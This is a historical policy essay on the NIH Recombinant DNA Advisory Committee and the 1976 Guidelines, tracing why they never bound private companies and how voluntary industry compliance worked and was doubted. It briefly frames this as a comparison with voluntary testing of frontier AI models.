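# The decline of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, voluntary compliance by industry, and the comparison with voluntary testing of frontier AI models

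## What were the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee and the NIH Guidelines?

The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) was a panel of outside experts that advised the director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) on genetic engineering from 1974 to 2019. NIH is the federal agency that funds much of American biomedical research. In June 1976, NIH issued a set of safety rules, the NIH Guidelines, based on the committee's draft, and enforced them by threatening to withdraw funding. This threat mattered to universities that depended on NIH grants but not to companies that paid for their own research, and companies soon began using genetic engineering in earnest.

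The committee's history shows what can happen to a review body when the work it reviews moves to firms it cannot compel to take part. Governments now face the same problem with frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, which public institutes in the United States and Britain test by agreement with the developers. What the committee lost over 45 years depends on what authority it had at the start.

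### From a postponed experiment to Asilomar

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different sources in the laboratory, then put it into a living cell. The method relies on bacterial enzymes that cut DNA at particular sequences. These enzymes can leave "sticky" ends, which let fragments from unrelated species join if the same enzyme cut both. Scientists attach the foreign fragment to a vector, usually a virus or a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that many bacteria carry apart from their chromosome). The vector carries the fragment into a host cell, which copies the foreign gene every time it divides. The favourite host was *Escherichia coli*, the best understood of all bacteria, which also lives in the human gut.

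The controversy began over the use of *E. coli* as a host. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to splice DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and one possible next step was to put the hybrid into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned Berg to object that this would put tumour-virus genes inside a bacterium that grows in people. Berg consulted colleagues and then postponed that step (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). Even then, there was little evidence of danger. SV40 had contaminated early polio vaccine, and the limited data on the several million people who received the contaminated vaccine suggested no change in cancer rates.

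The worry spread once the method became easy. At a conference in the summer of 1973, the biochemist Herbert Boyer described an enzyme that could splice DNA from different sources, and the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to examine the hazards. Berg led the resulting group, which published a letter in July 1974 asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and linking the DNA of animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA. The letter also asked the NIH director to appoint an advisory committee, and NIH established the RAC on 7 October 1974.

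The pause held until February 1975, when about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume with safeguards matched to the likely hazard, and that researchers should hold off on a few experiments for now. The RAC first met immediately afterwards and spent the rest of the year turning these principles into detailed rules. Many people wrote letters criticising the first full draft, mostly for being too lax. In December the members compared three versions and voted on them item by item.

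### Containment, and the experiments NIH forbade

The Guidelines relied on two forms of containment. Physical containment meant barriers and laboratory practices, in four levels from P1 to P4. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) gives the requirements and the expected cost.

| Level | What the laboratory needed | Extra cost, by NIH's estimate |
|---|---|---|
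| P1 | Ordinary good microbiological practice on an open bench | None to speak of |
| P2 | Limited access during experiments; a safety cabinet for work that throws up a lot of spray | Little, since most laboratories had the equipment |
| P3 | Separation from public areas, air flowing inward, all open-vessel work inside cabinets | About $5,000 per cabinet, one for every three workers; about $200 per square foot where the ventilation needed rebuilding |
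| P4 | A sealed facility with airlocks, showers, gas-tight glove boxes and sterilised waste | About $750,000 for two small rooms |

Biological containment meant using hosts and vectors that would do badly outside the laboratory. For *E. coli* it had three levels. EK1 was the standard laboratory strain, K-12, which does not normally settle in the human bowel, combined with vectors that rarely spread by themselves. EK2 required a deliberately weakened system in which the cloned DNA had no more than a one in 100 million chance of surviving in a natural environment. EK3 was an EK2 system that had also passed tests in animals, including humans or other primates. According to *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977), nobody had submitted an EK3 system by January 1977, so experiments that required EK3 had to wait.

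Nobody could say whether the organisms were dangerous, but NIH focused on preventing their escape because it reasoned that harm required a chain of events, which containment could break early. In its worked example of a low-risk experiment, the chance that an organism escapes is 1 in 100, the chance that it then survives is 1 in 10,000, and the chance that it finds somewhere to multiply is 1 in a million. The combined chance is one in a trillion, even if every later step towards disease is certain. However, that figure applies to a single organism, and a flask of culture holds an enormous number of them. NIH acknowledged this, and also that nobody could assign the probabilities for many experiments. It knew of no case in which the technique had produced a hazardous agent.

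The required containment level was higher when the source of the foreign DNA was more closely related to humans, partly because human-like proteins seemed more likely to affect people and primate tissue might carry viruses that infect them. DNA from a harmless bacterium that already exchanges genes with *E. coli* in nature required only P1 and EK1. Unsorted DNA from a monkey required either P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3, which did not exist.

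Six kinds of experiment were off limits altogether:

- using DNA from dangerous pathogens or from the riskier tumour viruses;
- deliberately cloning genes for potent toxins, such as botulinum toxin or snake venom;
- making plant diseases more virulent or able to attack more species;
- releasing any recombinant organism into the environment;
- giving microbes a drug resistance they do not acquire naturally, where that could spoil a treatment;
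- growing more than ten litres of a culture whose recombinant DNA was known to make a harmful product.

The RAC could grant exceptions to the ten-litre limit for work of direct benefit to society. Of the items on this list, this would matter most to manufacturers, who need to produce in large volumes.

### One experiment, from application to award

Suppose a university biologist with NIH funding wants to isolate a chicken gene in late 1976 using a "shotgun" experiment. The biologist would cut up all of the bird's DNA, put the fragments into bacteria and search for the right one. Singer lists the requirement for bird DNA as P3 and EK2. P3 means a laboratory with inward airflow and safety cabinets, and EK2 means one of the very few crippled bacterial systems that NIH had certified. William Gartland, the RAC's executive secretary, had proposed the route for the paperwork in a June 1976 memorandum,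 which NIH attached to its environmental statement.

The biologist assesses the hazard, names the containment levels and writes both into the grant application. The university's biohazards committee, the forerunner of the institutional biosafety committee (IBC), certifies that the facilities, procedures and training are in place. At NIH, the application goes to a study section, the panel of scientists that judges whether a project deserves funding. The panel independently assesses the containment and can recommend rejection if the applicant's plan is irresponsible.

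If the panel approves, the papers go to the Office of Recombinant DNA Activities, a small NIH office under Gartland that keeps a central register of projects and must clear each award. A dispute at this point would go to a committee of NIH officials, then to the RAC, and finally to NIH's Deputy Director for Science, though most applications would never get that far. Once the money arrives, the biologist begins work, and the university renews its certificate with each new budget period. The biologist must report any serious accident or long illness in the laboratory.

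Some months later the search succeeds, and the biologist has a pure colony of bacteria carrying one known gene. The biologist would now like to move it out of the expensive P3 room. The rules allowed P2 and EK1 containment for a well-characterised clone free of harmful genes, but NIH had to agree first. Gartland's office would send the data to the RAC or a subcommittee, or decide the request itself if an earlier case had settled the point.

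The RAC may look at the chicken experiment once, near the end, or not at all. Its influence came earlier, when its members drafted the table of containment levels and examined the crippled bacteria. The committee wrote rules and decided difficult cases much more than it inspected individual projects.

### In what sense the committee was a gatekeeper

Formally, the committee advised the NIH director, who made the decisions. In December 1975, its chairman, DeWitt Stetten, left the final drafting session to telephone the new director, Donald Fredrickson, and tell him that the country had its rules. According to Fredrickson's *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Stetten came back deflated and said, "He wants to have a public hearing on them". Fredrickson held the hearing in February 1976, sent the committee a list of questions and then made his own choices. For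 example, the committee's draft would have allowed the release of engineered organisms after enough testing, but Fredrickson banned it outright. He sided with the committee's 8 to 4 majority on a disputed relaxation of the rules for embryonic DNA from cold-blooded vertebrates.

The Guidelines were conditions on funding and did not have the force of law. The penalty for violating them was the loss of NIH grants and contracts, and there were no fines or inspectors with a right of entry. The first version bound only research that NIH supported (Congressional Research Service, 1982), although other federal agencies agreed to impose the same conditions on the scientists they funded. On the day of release, NIH (1976) announced that it expected other laboratories in the United States and abroad to adopt the rules too. Congress later considered a dozen bills that would have regulated recombinant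 DNA research by statute, but passed none.

In 1976, NIH considered doing nothing and leaving scientists to follow the Asilomar recommendations voluntarily. It rejected the idea partly because there was no sanction for ignoring the recommendations, and it expected the "currently high level of voluntary compliance" to decline over time. Fredrickson recalled that the Asilomar agreements were already losing their hold by the spring of that year. NIH's reasoning was a good argument for issuing the Guidelines, but it applied equally to every company whose compliance the Guidelines left voluntary.

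### Who sat on it, and who objected

The membership list Singer published for July 1976 has Stetten and thirteen others. Nearly all were biologists or medical researchers, and the one clear outsider was Emmette Redford, a professor of government in Texas. Some had a direct stake in the technique. David Hogness, who led the first drafting subcommittee, worked in the field and had signed the 1974 letter.

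The committee's first chairman was almost certainly Stetten, although the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* names Fredrickson. The official list of 1976, Singer's list and Fredrickson's own account all name Stetten, and Fredrickson became NIH director only in 1975, after the committee had begun to meet. The chairman's identity matters because Stetten was also the Deputy Director for Science, so under Gartland's scheme the same NIH official chaired the outside advisers and had the last word on disputed cases.

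In 1978, Joseph Califano, the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, enlarged the committee to include more members of the public and took over the power to appoint them from the NIH director. Ray Thornton, a former congressman, became chairman. Fredrickson had doubts about laypeople judging such technical questions, but later came to think they had helped to calm the politics.

Adding new members did not answer a more basic objection from the biochemist Erwin Chargaff, who argued that NIH had an irreconcilable conflict of interest because it funded most of the research and now proposed to police it. The structure supports his objection, since NIH staff ran the register, NIH panels checked the containment and an NIH official settled the appeals. But the first rules do not seem lenient towards NIH's own grantees. NIH pointed to one experiment, putting a harmless segment of SV40 into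 an *E. coli* plasmid, that required only minimal containment under the wording agreed at Asilomar but P3 or P4 under the Guidelines. If the committee's narrow membership skewed the 1976 rules, it probably made them more cautious. Fredrickson thought the drafters had badly needed specialists in infectious disease, who knew how unlikely it was that K-12 could become an epidemic germ. The rules were loosened later, from 1979 on.

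Separating the two roles also posed a practical difficulty. NIH could make a university follow the rules because it funded the university, so an independent body without a budget or a statute would have had no penalty to impose. NIH considered alternatives, including handing enforcement to the federal workplace-safety agency or asking for a new law, but it worried that legislation would be slow to pass and hard to revise as knowledge changed. Keeping the job at NIH kept the rules flexible, but it also meant that they applied only to institutions that received NIH funding.

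## Why did the Guidelines never bind private companies?

The Guidelines bound only institutions that received NIH support for recombinant DNA research. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Impacts of Applied Genetics* (1981), a study for Congress, they had come to cover all such research at those institutions. A university with one NIH-funded cloning project therefore had to apply the rules to every other cloning project on campus, even one that a company paid for. If it refused, NIH could suspend or end its funding for the offending project or for the whole institution.

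A company that took no NIH money had no grant to lose, so it could grow a hundred litres of engineered bacteria in its own building without telling NIH, and NIH could do nothing about it.

The other federal agencies had agreed to apply the same rules to the scientists they funded, though with some friction. The Department of Defense, which had no recombinant DNA projects at the time, at first reserved the right to deviate for reasons of national security but later dropped the claim. The National Science Foundation approved funding for an experiment with a species of yeast that NIH had not certified, arguing that an ambiguous passage in the Guidelines let it certify the yeast itself. NIH then rewrote the passage.

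NIH knew before it released the Guidelines that companies would be harder to bring under them. On 2 June 1976, three weeks before the release, Fredrickson met about 30 industry representatives. Some firms were already doing recombinant DNA research, but the representatives hesitated to commit to following the rules, mainly because they worried about trade secrets.

### No existing law clearly fitted

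In July 1976 Senators Edward Kennedy and Jacob Javits wrote to President Ford, urging him to extend the Guidelines to all research, including private work. That autumn the government set up a Federal Interagency Committee under Fredrickson to find out how. Officials from the regulatory agencies and their lawyers examined four statutes in detail, as Fredrickson told a Senate subcommittee in his *Summary Statement on Recombinant DNA Technology* (1977). Each had a gap, and the Office of Technology Assessment later explained most of them:

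- The Occupational Safety and Health Act required employers to protect workers from "recognized hazards", and nobody had shown that recombinant organisms were hazardous.
- The Toxic Substances Control Act covered "chemical substances". The head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) thought this included a recombinant DNA molecule but doubted that it included a living bacterium carrying one, since the same reading might take in all living things.
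- The Hazardous Materials Transportation Act applied to dangerous goods in transit.
- Section 361 of the Public Health Service Act allowed regulations to prevent the spread of communicable disease, but a court might have demanded evidence that recombinant DNA caused any.

In March 1977 the Interagency Committee concluded that no existing statute or combination of statutes would clearly cover all recombinant DNA research. It thought opponents could challenge broader readings of these statutes in court, and it recommended a new law.

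This finding concerned legal risk, which the government might have chosen to take. In November 1976, two environmental groups had petitioned the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW), NIH's parent department, to use section 361. Burke Zimmerman, a House staff member, reported that the administration looked at the option again about a year later. He wrote in *The Recombinant DNA Act* that it would have worked legally, but that many people thought it would set an undesirable precedent for regulating other activities. His concession carries some weight because he was promoting a new bill at the time and had every reason to play down the old law, but no court ever tested the point.

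Britain did use a general safety law. From August 1978, regulations under the Health and Safety at Work Act required British scientists to notify a national advisory group of proposed experiments.

NIH also considered using patents to make companies follow the Guidelines. Stanford and the University of California had applied for a patent on the basic method of making recombinant DNA, which came out of NIH-funded work. Companies would need a licence to use the method commercially, and NIH could make compliance with the Guidelines a condition of that licence. Most of the industry representatives who replied to NIH found this acceptable, with reservations, according to NIH's *The Patenting of Recombinant DNA Research Inventions Developed Under DHEW Support* (1977). However, NIH understood that research use did not infringe a patent, so a company could have done its laboratory work without a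 licence. NIH concluded that patent agreements were not an adequate substitute for legislation, though it still wanted licensees to promise to meet the containment standards.

### A company president asks for a law

On 30 March 1977 Ronald Cape, president of the Cetus Corporation in Berkeley, California, told a House subcommittee that the Guidelines "lack clout" with any company that received no NIH funds. Cape called this a loophole and said a federal law to close it was in the public interest. He supported the Interagency Committee's proposals, but wanted full public discussion before Congress passed anything. His testimony appears in the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977).

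Cetus had not yet started recombinant DNA work, but it was hiring staff and planning a laboratory. Cape promised that all its work in the field would fully comply with the Guidelines. He said that compliance would cost "a lot of money" straight away, while most of the appealing products would not make a profit for many years, and that Cetus could not make specific plans until it knew what the law would be. Cape did not mention competitors, but a company that intends to pay for containment has an interest in a law that makes its rivals pay too.

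Maxine Singer of NIH had made a similar case at a National Academy of Sciences forum three weeks earlier. She saw an urgent need for enforceable rules for research done without federal money. She also argued that NIH should not enforce them, because it was a principal sponsor of the research.

Cape may not have been typical. Drug companies told *Chemical & Engineering News* in 1977 that they were following the Guidelines voluntarily, and the magazine reported that they expected to cope with federal laws better than other laboratories would, according to a clipping filed with Fornell (1977), *Letter from G. Willard Fornell to Norman J. Letker*. But the Office of Technology Assessment wrote in 1981 that companies had sought to avoid statutory regulation. Secrecy was one concern. The complaint in *Letter from Norman J. Latker to Holders of HEW Institutional Patent Agreements* was that a proposed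 law would put everyone's research plans, including those without federal funding, into government hands without better protection for proprietary information.

### The bills

The first of the dozen bills was introduced in February 1977, and three of them matter most here. The dates and outcomes come mainly from Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*.

| Bill | What it would have required | Where it stopped |
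|---|---|---|
| S. 1217, April 1977 | As HEW drafted it, registration of every project and a licence for every facility, covering production as well as research | A Senate committee reported it in July 1977; it was on the table by October and never reached the floor |
| H.R. 11192, February 1978 | Two years of the Guidelines' safety rules for everyone, with inspections, $5,000 civil penalties and court injunctions | Two House committees reported it in March and April 1978; it never reached the floor |
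| S. 2234, January 1980 | Notice to HEW of genetic engineering work by anyone the Guidelines did not cover | Referred to a Senate committee, which took no action |

S. 1217 began as the administration's bill, built on the Interagency Committee's recommendations. The drafters covered any "production or use" of recombinant DNA because nobody could say where research ended and pilot manufacture began. Senator Kennedy introduced the bill and then rewrote it radically, and scientists and their organisations campaigned hard against it. Some had opposed any legislation from the start, including Hogness (1977), who had helped draft the Guidelines and argued against legislation in a letter that January, before any of the bills existed. Scientists who lobbied against the bills also circulated new reports, some still in draft, suggesting the research was less dangerous than feared.

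H.R. 11192, sponsored by Representatives Harley Staggers and Paul Rogers, was an attempt to save the idea by narrowing it. Fredrickson personally called it "the most promising solution yet proposed" for national standards. The bill adopted the Guidelines' containment rules but left out the administrative part, which made no sense for anyone without an NIH grant. Instead, the Secretary of HEW would have had the power to inspect laboratories and could have delegated most of that work to local biosafety committees. The bill also included a fine, which was meant for companies because the Secretary could already punish universities by suspending their grants.

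The hardest dispute was over local rules. The bill allowed a city or state to be stricter than the federal government only where this was necessary to protect health or the environment. University administrations lobbied for strong federal pre-emption, and environmental and public interest groups lobbied against it.

Little of the debate was about companies. According to Zimmerman, everyone involved in drafting the bills agreed that the Guidelines were sound and should apply to private work. Zimmerman blamed the bills' failure in 1977 on the many amendments about procedure and on scientists who misunderstood administrative law. The second explanation is somewhat self-serving, since Zimmerman worked on the legislation. The Office of Technology Assessment gave more weight to the scientists' lobbying, the growing belief that the risks were low, and the RAC's expanded role. On either account,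 the most visible opposition came from university scientists, who already had to follow the Guidelines, and the bills' failure spared both them and the companies from new legislation.

By 1980, proposed legislation had become much less ambitious. Senator Adlai Stevenson's S. 2234 would only have let the government know who was doing recombinant DNA work, and even that bill did not pass.

### Fredrickson's case against a statute

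Fredrickson asked Congress for a law in 1977 and backed a bill in 1978, but by 1979 he hoped nobody would revive the attempt. In his history of the Guidelines, he came back to NIH's earlier worry that formal rules would be hard to revise. Guidelines could change continually and disappear once nobody needed them, whereas some of what he called the "medieval features" of the first bills kept reappearing in later ones. He also wanted responsibility for safety to return to the research institutions.

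Fredrickson's earlier interest in a federal law came partly from his fear of a "Balkanization" of the research, with each town and state writing its own rules. A federal law could have prevented that. Once the threat of local rules faded, he had less reason to want one.

Fredrickson's own account weakens the argument that guidelines were more flexible than a statute. NIH saw within six months that the 1976 Guidelines needed revision, but it had included no procedure for revising them, and they barely changed for two and a half years. A statute need not have been slower to change, since H.R. 11192 would have let the Secretary exempt harmless work by a simple order.

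Critics also doubted that NIH should oversee industry. Like Chargaff, the Office of Technology Assessment saw a conflict between promoting research and regulating it, and it suggested that another agency, or another part of the department, might do the job better. Fredrickson saw the same conflict and told the RAC in June 1980 that NIH must avoid becoming a regulator, whereas his critics concluded that the companies needed a real one. His case for flexible rules seems strong for universities, because NIH could enforce the rules by threatening to withdraw grants. It is much weaker for companies, which were free to ignore the rules however easily NIH could revise them.

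### The places that did bind companies

Some towns and states set binding rules for private laboratories, which Congress would not do. American states have a general power to protect their residents' health and safety and can delegate it to towns, so a local rule could apply to any laboratory in the area, regardless of who funded the work.

Cambridge, Massachusetts, is the best-known case. In 1976 its mayor, Alfred Vellucci, tried to stop recombinant DNA work at Harvard, and at the city council's request Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology held off on experiments that needed P3 containment. A review board of eight citizens studied the question from August and reported in January 1977. Dalton's *DNA, Eventually*, in the *Harvard Crimson*, reported that the council extended the moratorium by 30 days, though Vellucci wanted 90. On 7 February the council passed an ordinance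 that allowed the work under the Guidelines with some extra restrictions. Time's *Doomsday* described the ordinance's standards as only slightly stricter than NIH's.

Berkeley passed an ordinance requiring private research to conform to the Guidelines, which put Cetus under the kind of duty Cape had asked Congress to impose. Princeton, Amherst and neighboring Emeryville adopted similar measures. Maryland and New York passed state laws that the Office of Technology Assessment called the most comprehensive.

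The objections to local rules were fairly obvious. Towns lacked NIH's expertise, a patchwork of rules would cause confusion, and an escaped organism could spread beyond the town that regulated it. A company that disliked one town's ordinance could also build its laboratory in another. In any case, by 1981 there was little effort to pass new local rules and little activity under the existing ones.

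### The committee votes for mandatory rules

On 1 June 1978 six senators, including Kennedy, wrote to Califano, the Secretary of HEW. They admitted that legislation would probably fail and urged him to use his existing powers. That December Califano directed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to take steps towards requiring companies seeking approval for products made with recombinant DNA to show that they had followed the Guidelines. He also asked the EPA to review its own authority. Califano believed that the two agencies together could bring virtually all American recombinant DNA research under the rules.

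The FDA published a notice of its intention, and several respondents questioned whether the agency had the legal authority to regulate private research. In response, Fredrickson and FDA commissioner Donald Kennedy drafted a supplement to the Guidelines that set out procedures for companies to comply voluntarily.

In May 1979 the RAC voted by nine to six, with six abstentions, to support the principle that institutions without NIH funding should have to comply with the Guidelines. The nine were fewer than half of the 21 members who took part. Califano had enlarged the committee only months before, but despite its advice he decided to carry on developing the voluntary scheme, which became Part VI of the Guidelines in January 1980.

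## How did voluntary compliance by companies work, and did they comply?

In Part VI of the Guidelines, NIH asked companies to behave as if they had an NIH grant. A company could set up its own institutional biosafety committee and have NIH check the membership. It could also register its experiments, ask NIH what an unclear rule meant, and submit new combinations of host and vector for certification. All of these steps were voluntary. *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (1983), by Bernard Talbot, then a senior official at NIH, lists them.

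The scheme copied the rules for universities, with changes to suit business. Some of the details below come from NIH's *Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1994), a later edition that kept the voluntary scheme.

| | University with NIH money for recombinant DNA | Company without it |
|---|---|---|
| Local committee | Had to have one, with at least a fifth of its members from outside | Could set one up to the same standard |
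| Members with a financial interest in a project | Could not review it | Could review it (1994 edition), unless they worked on it or were the outside members |
| More than ten litres of culture | Needed NIH's approval | Could ask for NIH's approval |
| Penalty for a breach | Loss of NIH money, or a duty to get NIH's approval before starting any recombinant DNA project | None |

The rule on financial interests was looser for companies than for universities because employees usually have a stake in what their company sells. Under the university rule, hardly anyone on a company's committee could have reviewed anything. The looser rule made the committees workable, but it also let people who stood to gain from a project vote on it. In the 1977 *Chemical & Engineering News* article filed with Fornell's letter, firms worried that outsiders on a biosafety committee would learn their research plans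 and endanger later patents. They would have preferred committees made up entirely of employees, some from unrelated departments such as personnel, but Part VI did not allow this.

The most elaborate provisions protected trade secrets. The Freedom of Information Act requires federal agencies to release their records on request, with an exception for trade secrets, but a company could not be sure in advance how an official would apply the exception. Part VI let the company find out first by lending its papers to NIH, marked as company property. The health department's freedom of information officer then decided whether NIH would have to release them on request. If so, the company could take everything back, and under the 1994 rules NIH could not keep even a summary.

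NIH also protected the papers that the company did leave with it. In the 1994 edition, NIH promised to consult the company about any request for information marked as confidential, and to give 15 days' warning before releasing it, unless there was an imminent hazard to the public or the environment. Committee members counted as government employees for this purpose, so a member who leaked a trade secret could face prosecution. The RAC also discussed company applications in closed session, and NIH consulted the company on the content of any public notice.

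### The ten-litre limit

Under Part VI, a company dealt mostly with its own committee or with NIH staff. It dealt directly with the RAC when it wanted to grow more than ten litres of engineered bacteria.

In 1976 the limit covered only cultures whose recombinant DNA was known to make a harmful product. By 1980 it covered every recombinant culture unless the DNA was "rigorously characterized" and free of harmful sequences, and NIH decided whether it met that test. A company making a harmless hormone now had to show that it was harmless before producing it in quantity. Each further increase in volume needed new approval, which many industry representatives thought pointless, according to the Office of Technology Assessment.

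Irving Johnson, a research vice president at the drug company Eli Lilly, thought the ten-litre limit had never been reasonable. He wrote in *Human Insulin from Recombinant DNA Technology* (1983) that few of the scientists at Asilomar had imagined anyone growing recombinant organisms on a large scale. The scientists there chose ten litres because an ordinary laboratory centrifuge could not conveniently handle much more. He added that drug companies already contained much larger volumes, and that nobody had suggested a safe organism became more dangerous in larger amounts.

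The last point is true, but it assumes that the organism is safe, which is what the review was supposed to establish. If a strain turned out to be harmful, volume would matter a great deal, because a factory tank holds thousands of times as many bacteria as a ten-litre flask.

### Insulin, from the flask to the factory

Lilly had made insulin from the pancreases of pigs and cattle since 1922. In the early 1970s it began to worry about running short, because the supply of pancreases depended on how much meat people ate, while the number of diabetics using insulin kept rising. Bacteria that made human insulin would end Lilly's dependence on the meat supply.

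The company hired Genentech, a new Californian firm, to produce such bacteria. Genentech had the human insulin gene synthesised at the City of Hope Medical Center. Insulin consists of two protein chains, and Genentech's scientists put the genes for both into *E. coli* K-12, purified the chains and joined them. The partners announced their success on 6 September 1978, but this was still a laboratory result. It took repeated fermentations of ten litres or less to obtain a few milligrams of each chain.

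In June 1979 Lilly sent the RAC the first application to exceed the limit. Part VI did not exist yet, and there was no procedure for judging such a request. At its September meeting the committee adopted a procedure requiring applicants to describe their laboratory practices and containment equipment, and it recommended that NIH approve Lilly's application. A month later the NIH director allowed the company to use 150-litre vessels.

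Lilly next sought permission to work at 2,000 litres. Its submission included detailed engineering specifications for the equipment and monitoring systems, and the proposed operating procedures. Before NIH gave permission in 1980, RAC representatives and NIH officials visited the plant to see how the company would contain the bacteria. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, the federal research body for workplace hazards, also inspected Lilly's facilities and published a favourable report.

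Clinical trials began in Britain in July 1980, and Lilly built production plants in Indianapolis and Liverpool. It filed its drug application with the FDA on 14 May 1982 and received approval by the end of the year. By early 1983 it was routinely using 10,000-gallon fermentors, which hold almost 3,800 times the original limit. Johnson does not explain how NIH handled this last increase.

The committee never routinely examined other companies' plants in this way, because it soon asked for less information. In April 1980 NIH published containment recommendations for large-scale work. Companies were to appoint a biological safety officer and, for P3 work, monitor their workers' health. With those standards in place, the RAC decided in September 1980 that applications had to state the containment level but no longer had to describe the equipment. The committee still examined the DNA, the organism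 and whether the proposed level was high enough. The company's own biosafety committee was to judge whether the factory met that level.

Lilly's application is the best evidence that voluntary review could work. The company waited about four months for its first permission, handed over its engineering plans and let officials in to inspect. But Lilly was not a typical applicant. It was about to sell the first medicine made with recombinant DNA, it expected the public to be nervous, and it needed the FDA's approval to sell the drug. Six months before Lilly applied in June 1979, the FDA had issued a notice about requiring companies to show that they had followed the Guidelines. The FDA never issued those rules, but Lilly could not have known that, and a company that had ignored the RAC might have been unable to sell its insulin.

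### Why a company would bother

Companies that were further from selling a drug had other reasons to comply. The Office of Technology Assessment thought the most important were lawsuits and the threat of a new law.

If someone living near a fermentation plant fell ill and sued the company for negligence, they would have to show that it had failed to take reasonable care. The court would probably use the Guidelines to decide what reasonable care meant for engineered bacteria, since nothing else covered the subject. Although the Guidelines were voluntary, following them would give a company a good defence, and ignoring them would make it more likely to lose.

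This gave companies a reason to comply without any action by NIH, but it had limits. The neighbour would also have to prove that the bacteria had caused the illness, which would be difficult when nobody knew of any illness caused by recombinant bacteria. And a careless company would not be sued if its bacteria never made anyone noticeably ill.

The threat of legislation was strongest in 1977 and 1978, when Congress seemed likely to act. Companies that had lived through those years knew that a scandal could revive the bills. The Office of Technology Assessment worried that companies entering the field later might be tempted to take shortcuts, because they had not experienced that threat and were trying to catch up with competitors.

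Complying was also fairly cheap, at least for drug companies. The large-scale recommendations resembled what they already did to keep their products free of contamination. Upjohn's existing laboratories more than met the P2 requirements in 1977, according to the article in Fornell's file, and the company planned to build a P3 laboratory the following year. Ronald Wiegand of Abbott Laboratories said that meeting the Guidelines was not difficult. Keeping the written records to prove it did take time and money, but drug companies were used to that from dealing with the FDA. General Electric, which was doing basic research towards a bacterial host safer than *E. coli*, had to satisfy its insurers as well.

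These were established companies that already had safety officers and medical programmes, whereas a start-up would have had to pay to set up most of this from scratch. The timing helped, though, because the public argument over recombinant DNA came before most companies had invested much, so they could design containment into new buildings instead of adding it later.

The government also tried to reward compliance directly. On 13 January 1977 the Commerce Department announced in the *Federal Register* that the Patent Office would speed up applications for inventions involving recombinant DNA. Applicants doing such research had to certify that it followed the Guidelines. The Patent Office would then examine their applications out of turn, which could save up to six months. The examination would be just as strict.

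The certificate had a large exception, which let applicants depart from the Guidelines where full compliance would reveal proprietary information or forfeit patent rights. The department's *Questions and Answers Regarding the Accelerated Processing of Recombinant DNA Inventions* explains the exception. Full compliance meant telling the government about an experiment before starting it. The law did not adequately protect this information from further release, which could count as publication. In most foreign countries, publication before filing made a patent impossible, and in the United States it gave the inventor one year to file. Few inventors would have given up their foreign patents to save six months, so demanding full compliance would not have sped up disclosure or made laboratories safer.

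The Commerce Department's offer of faster patent processing lasted six weeks. Califano urged the department to withdraw it. On 14 February, Howard Bremmer (1977) told the Secretary of Commerce that he found this distressing, because the offer encouraged private industry to follow the Guidelines. Ten days later the department suspended the offer while the Interagency Committee considered what to do about private research. The Department of Commerce's *Commerce Suspends Accelerated Processing of Patents on DNA Research Inventions* (1977) describes the suspension as temporary, with an exception for laboratory equipment that made the research safer. The Office of Technology Assessment did not include faster patent processing among the reasons it gave in 1981 for companies' compliance, and an offer that lasted six weeks in early 1977 can explain very little of what companies did under Part VI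 three years later.

### The doubts in 1981

The Office of Technology Assessment thought the Guidelines were a reasonable solution for universities, but it was much less sure about companies. It questioned whether companies would want to comply and whether the committee could do the job if they did.

The RAC began reviewing large-scale applications in September 1979, but it had no expert in industrial fermentation until January 1981. At the March 1980 meeting, members were unsure which federal or state safety rules already applied to ordinary fermentation in the drug industry. Several were uneasy about continuing to make recommendations under these conditions, and in September 1980 the committee resolved that it needed a fermentation expert.

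In the meantime, much of the expertise came from industry. Lilly's scientists attended RAC meetings, testified in both houses of Congress, and sent NIH comments on the Guidelines and proposed amendments. When a working group of the Interagency Committee looked at industrial practices, it invited a formal statement from Lilly. Johnson and Bernard Davis of Harvard Medical School responded with a document on the safety of K-12, the reliability of commercial equipment and the training of operators. The information may well have been sound, and it is hard to see who else could have supplied it in 1980, but the committee was poorly placed to tell if something was missing.

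A company could also legitimately withhold information. Under the advance check on trade secrets, it could withdraw papers that the department thought could be released, even if the committee needed them. One application that the RAC turned down shows why full information mattered. The applicant had not mentioned that the species supplying the DNA could make a potent nerve toxin, and the committee found out only because one member happened to know the species. The Office of Technology Assessment does not identify the applicant, who may have been a university scientist.

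Some members objected to discussing company applications in closed sessions and stayed away in protest. As a result, those applications had fewer and probably less sceptical reviewers than university ones.

NIH did little to monitor projects after approving them. It had granted some early applications on condition that it could inspect the facilities, and it made at least one inspection. After September 1980, a working group of RAC members could still visit companies occasionally, but only to gather information. If the visitors had found a company breaking the rules, NIH could not have punished it.

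The members knew all this, and at a meeting in June 1980 they debated whether they should be reviewing companies at all. Patricia King, a lawyer on the committee, made the sharpest case against it. "Voluntary compliance is the worst of all possible worlds," she said. In her view, the committee achieved none of the aims of regulation, and companies did not get the benefits of being unregulated. The committee only put a stamp of approval on what a company chose to show it, and had no authority to do more.

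King worried that if the RAC approved a fermentation plant, the public would assume that a federal body had made sure it was safe and would continue to do so, when the committee had only read an application. An unreviewed plant might at least have kept people aware of the need for a real regulator.

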